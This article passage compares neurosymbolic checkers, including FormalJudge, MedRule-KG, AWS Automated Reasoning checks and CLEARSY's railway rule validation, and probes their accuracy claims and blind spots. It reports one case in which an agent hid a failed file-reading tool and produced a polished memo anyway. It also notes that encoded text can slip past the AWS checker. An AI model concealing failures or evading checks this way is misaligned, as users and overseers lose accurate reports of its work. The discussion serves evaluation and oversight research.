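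$$\phi_{\text{budget}} := f_{\text{total}} \le f_{\text{limit}}, \qquad \phi_{\text{allergy}} := \neg f_{\text{containsAllergen}},$$

where $\neg$ means "not". The order is safe only if both rules hold:

$$\Phi_{\text{safe}} = \phi_{\text{budget}} \wedge \phi_{\text{allergy}}.$$

Finally, Z3, a solver that works out whether logical formulas hold, returns the verdict. It passes a $24 meal without fish and fails one with fish, however well the agent argues for it.

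### FormalJudge against other judges

Zhou and colleagues used FormalJudge and several language-model judges to assess the work of seven AI agents on three sets of tasks. The table shows accuracy with Claude 4.5 Opus as the underlying model, averaged over the agents.

| Tasks | Plain judge | Judge given organized records | Judge that writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools safely | 59.9% | 65.3% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
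| Meeting a user's constraints | 66.2% | 67.3% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Admitting failure | 65.4% | 73.9% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

FormalJudge was the most accurate method for every agent on all three sets. Even with a model of 7 billion parameters, it was more than 90% accurate on the third set at judging agents ten times that size.

In one task from the third set, an agent had to summarize a document on media ethics. The file-reading tool failed, but the agent wrote a polished policy memo anyway. The plain judge labeled this honest. FormalJudge recorded that the tool had failed, the agent had given a substantial answer, and the agent had not disclosed the failure. One of its rules classifies that combination as deception.

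FormalJudge's lead on this set is probably exaggerated. The researchers created the deceptive cases by breaking the agents' tools, and they expected an agent to count as deceptive if it gave a substantial answer without disclosing the failure. This criterion is almost the same as FormalJudge's rule, though the instructions for the Python judge listed similar checks. For the other two sets, frontier models, including Claude 4.5 Opus, decided the right answers, so accuracy there means agreement with other learned judges.

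It's also unclear how much the solver contributes. Once the facts are fixed, a line of Python could apply the dinner rules just as reliably. Much of the gain may come from asking the model narrow questions one at a time, but the main comparison doesn't include a version that asks the same questions and combines the answers in Python. For the tasks about users' constraints, another language model combines the results, so the verdict doesn't come from the solver alone.

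### Where the guarantee stops

Suppose the agent orders a salad with Worcestershire sauce in the dressing. The model that records the facts misses the anchovies in the sauce, as a word search of the recipe would, and records "contains no allergen". From that fact, the solver produces a valid proof that the order satisfies the allergy rule and is safe, but the person still gets fish. The budget rule is more dependable because ordinary code reads the prices.

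Small error rates add up when a verdict needs many facts. If a model gets each of $n$ facts right with probability $q$, and its errors are independent, it gets them all right with probability $q^n$. For ten facts at 98% each,

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82,$$

so about 18% of outputs would have at least one wrong fact. Not every wrong fact changes the verdict, and the share would be lower if the errors clustered in a few difficult outputs. But to get all ten facts right 99% of the time with independent errors, the model would need to be about 99.9% accurate on each.

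Zhou and colleagues found that most of FormalJudge's remaining errors came from its language models, when they split up the request or extracted the facts. They also call the design immune to persuasion because the solver ignores an agent's explanations, but the model that extracts the facts still reads text the agent wrote and could be misled by it.

The model can also get a rule wrong. In another example from Zhou and colleagues, a user planning a trip to Paris says that if they fly, their hotel booking must start on the day they arrive. The agent books a flight that lands on March 16 and a hotel from March 15. The solver correctly rejects the trip. But the formal rule only requires the booking to start on or after the arrival date, so it would also accept a hotel from March 18, leaving the traveller without a room for two nights.

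Such mistakes are common and hard to notice. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) examined 950 translations by language models of ordinary-language problems into formal language. In 260 of them (27%), the solver gave the expected verdict even though the translation was not logically equivalent to a reference version. Some of the 260 may be reasonable readings of a vague problem, but a correct verdict on one case is still weak evidence that the translation is right.

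### When the rules define the right answer

Su's *MedRule-KG* (2025) uses fixed rules to correct a language model's answers about whether two drugs are safe together. Under its three rules, a pair is unsafe if one drug inhibits an enzyme that breaks down the other, or if both lengthen the heart's QT interval, and is otherwise safe. On 90 drug pairs, the model scored 76.7% alone and 90.0% when the prompt included the relevant facts and rules. The score was 100% when a program replaced every answer that broke the rules.

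Su's program was bound to score 100%, because its rules also determined the correct answers. It would have scored 100% even with coin tosses in place of the model's answers, since it would have corrected every wrong toss. The score shows that the code works, but not that the drugs are safe together. The 90.0% is more informative, because it suggests that a model can misapply simple rules even when it is given the rules and facts.

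The other figures are not entirely reliable either. Su reports 12 false alarms for the version that scored 90.0%, but that score on 90 pairs allows only nine errors. In a second paper with the same scores, Su says that 70 of the pairs involve at least one of the dangers. If so, answering "unsafe" every time would have scored 78%, slightly more than the model scored on its own.

The third rule could be dangerous. Sildenafil and nitroglycerin are dangerous together, but not because of a shared enzyme or the QT interval, so if the model correctly answered "unsafe", the program would change the answer to "safe". A safer program would let the rules add warnings but never remove them, and would return "not evaluated" when neither of the first two rules applied.

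*Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) tested a rule-based checking program on tables from simulated cancer trials with planted errors. The program found every error when the tables used the labels it was programmed to recognize. After the researchers replaced some labels with others of similar meaning, it found 53% of the errors using exact matches, 59% using approximate spelling matches, and 99% when GPT-5.2 matched the labels. The arithmetic checks were the same each time, so the difference came from the matching. The program had rules for every type of planted error, so these figures don't measure its coverage of errors in real trials.

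### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

AWS sells a hybrid checker of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks. A customer uploads a document, such as a staff handbook, and language models turn it into variables and formal rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this example:

$$\text{full-time} \wedge (\text{months employed} > 12) \Rightarrow \text{eligible for parental leave}.$$

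Suppose an employee writes that she works full-time and has been with her employer for 18 months, and a chatbot tells her that she can take parental leave. Several language models independently translate the exchange into values for the rule's variables. A solver then finds that the answer follows from the rule, so the result is "valid". An answer that contradicts the rules is "invalid", and one that could be true or false depending on unstated conditions is "satisfiable".

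Each variable has a description in ordinary English, and AWS calls these descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy. If the description of "months employed" doesn't mention units, a model may turn "2 years" into 2 instead of 24, so the checker won't confirm a correct answer.

The solver is most useful when several conditions interact. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives the example of a senior with $35.40 who asks whether she can afford to visit a park in the low season. The ordinary senior price is $35.75, so a chatbot answers no. The solver finds that she can afford the visit if she buys $15 of park credit for $9, which reduces her discount but lowers the total to about $35.34. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer.

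AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025). An and colleagues, most of whom work for AWS, report a "soundness" of 99.4%, meaning that wrong approvals made up 0.6% of all decisions. A checker that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure, so the next table gives more detail, calculated from their counts for 1,689 statements.

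| | Unsupported statements not approved | Valid statements approved | Approvals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, default setting | 98.2% | 14.9% | 94.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 95.2% | 28.0% | 92.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 93.7% | 35.4% | 92.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 91.2% | 55.0% | 92.7% |

By default, the product approved only 169 of 1,131 valid statements. It wrongly approved 10 statements, compared with 49 for Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking. But because it approved so few statements overall, each approval was only slightly more trustworthy than one of Sonnet's. A company that blocked every unapproved answer would lose about 85% of its chatbot's correct answers, though careful work on the policy might reduce this loss.

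By default, all three translating models must agree. This requirement cut wrong approvals from 27 with one translation to 10, but it also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169. Agreement can't catch a mistake that all three models make. In tests by Singh and colleagues, agreement among five translations was a useful but imperfect sign that a translation was faithful.

### Text that the checker can't translate

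A "valid" result covers only the parts of the text that the models translated. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for fake notes, the checker may treat the statement as valid. Similarly, a clinic's policy might have a variable for dose size but none for frequency, so the checker could pass advice to take an otherwise safe dose every hour.

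The product reports the phrases it could not translate, along with a separate "no translations" finding. But the overall result is the worst finding in a ranking that leaves out "no translations", so an application that reads only the overall result could miss the warning. When the models disagree about what the text means, the product returns "translation ambiguous" with up to two competing readings, and the application can ask the user which is right.

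AWS also warns that if any part of the text is encoded, the product may not evaluate any of it. An attacker could use this to avoid the check, so an application should treat a missing result as a failure. The product reports its findings but never blocks anything itself, so the customer's software decides what to do.

### Counting the rules that nobody has written

Companies that use such a checker need to know how much of the source document its rules cover. Lecomte and Germain (2026) measured this for railway data in *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*. They work for CLEARSY, a French company that checks the data used by the European Train Control System, such as speed limits and the positions of transponders on the track. In 2019, a French high-speed train went through a turnout at 165 km/h where the limit was 100 km/h, and investigators recommended checking such data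 with formal proof tools.

Lecomte and Germain took 147 rules from four of the system's specifications. Only 43 can be checked from the track data alone. Of the other 104, 45 require decoding the messages sent to trains, 30 require simulating the onboard computer, 19 concern operating procedures and 10 concern how messages are encoded. The team has formalized 22 of the 43, or 51% of the rules it can check and 15% of all 147. The company's checker has 82 rules, but 60 are its own engineering checks, so the total overstates how many of the specifications' rules it covers.

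The solver also distinguishes rules that pass from rules that have nothing to check. The team ran 42 rules on a track layout with deliberate mistakes. The layout violated seven rules, passed 28, and had no relevant data for the other seven. A layout without loops, for instance, can't pass or fail a rule about loop length. Counting the seven rules without data as passes would have raised the total from 28 to 35.

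This method suits a published standard, which contains a finite number of requirements, but drug interactions have no such agreed list. Even the railway figure depends on the catalogue, which Claude helped to compile. If the catalogue is missing a requirement, the figure would overstate coverage.

A rule can also be present but wrong. Unlike a wrong fact, which affects one output, a wrong rule lets the same error through every time until someone notices. For example, transponders in the same group must be at least 5 meters apart. The solver multiplies distances by 100, so the formal rule has to use 500. If the rule used 5 instead, the solver would accept two transponders 2 meters apart, because their scaled distance would be 200. Some early drafts of the distance rules did use unscaled values, and the team had to correct them.

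### Who checks the rules that a model drafts

Claude drafted all 82 railway rules. Models also write some of the search rules for finding flaws in code. Using models this way makes writing new rules much less work. *interwhen* (2026) treats the drafting as one-time work spread over all later checks. That is reasonable for a stable standard, but company policies change, and each change requires new drafts and new tests.

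*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes how AWS has automated part of this work with a process that revises a policy until it passes the customer's tests. This saves effort, but it can miss mistakes that the tests don't cover. Suppose a customer tests the parental leave rule on one employee who has worked for 6 months and another who has worked for 18. A rule with a threshold of 10 months would pass both tests, although the handbook requires more than 12. The customer would need to test someone at 11 or 12 months to find the mistake.

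Models can also help check the drafts. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) combines an ordinary program, which rejects contradictory or meaningless rules, with a language model that judges whether the remaining rules match the original instructions. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translate a formal rule back into English, formalize it again and compare the two formal versions. They tested this method on Texas statutes.

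Singh and colleagues tested a similar round trip on their own problems, and it scored 0.578 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model they had trained to recognize faithful translations scored 0.950, but it is a learned judge and also makes errors.

People therefore still have to compare the rules with the source. AWS now links each rule to the sentences it came from, so a personnel manager can check it without reading formal logic. It also lists the document's statements alongside the rules each one supports, which makes a missing rule easier to spot. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* describes a screen where the customer reviews proposed repairs before accepting them, though a busy customer could accept them without reading them.

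CLEARSY is stricter and requires an engineer other than the designer to review every rule, as it did before it used Claude. Reviewers look for rules that are too broad or too narrow, and for mistakes in units. Lecomte and Germain have not yet published how long the reviews take or how many drafts are rejected, so nobody can say how much money the drafting saves overall.
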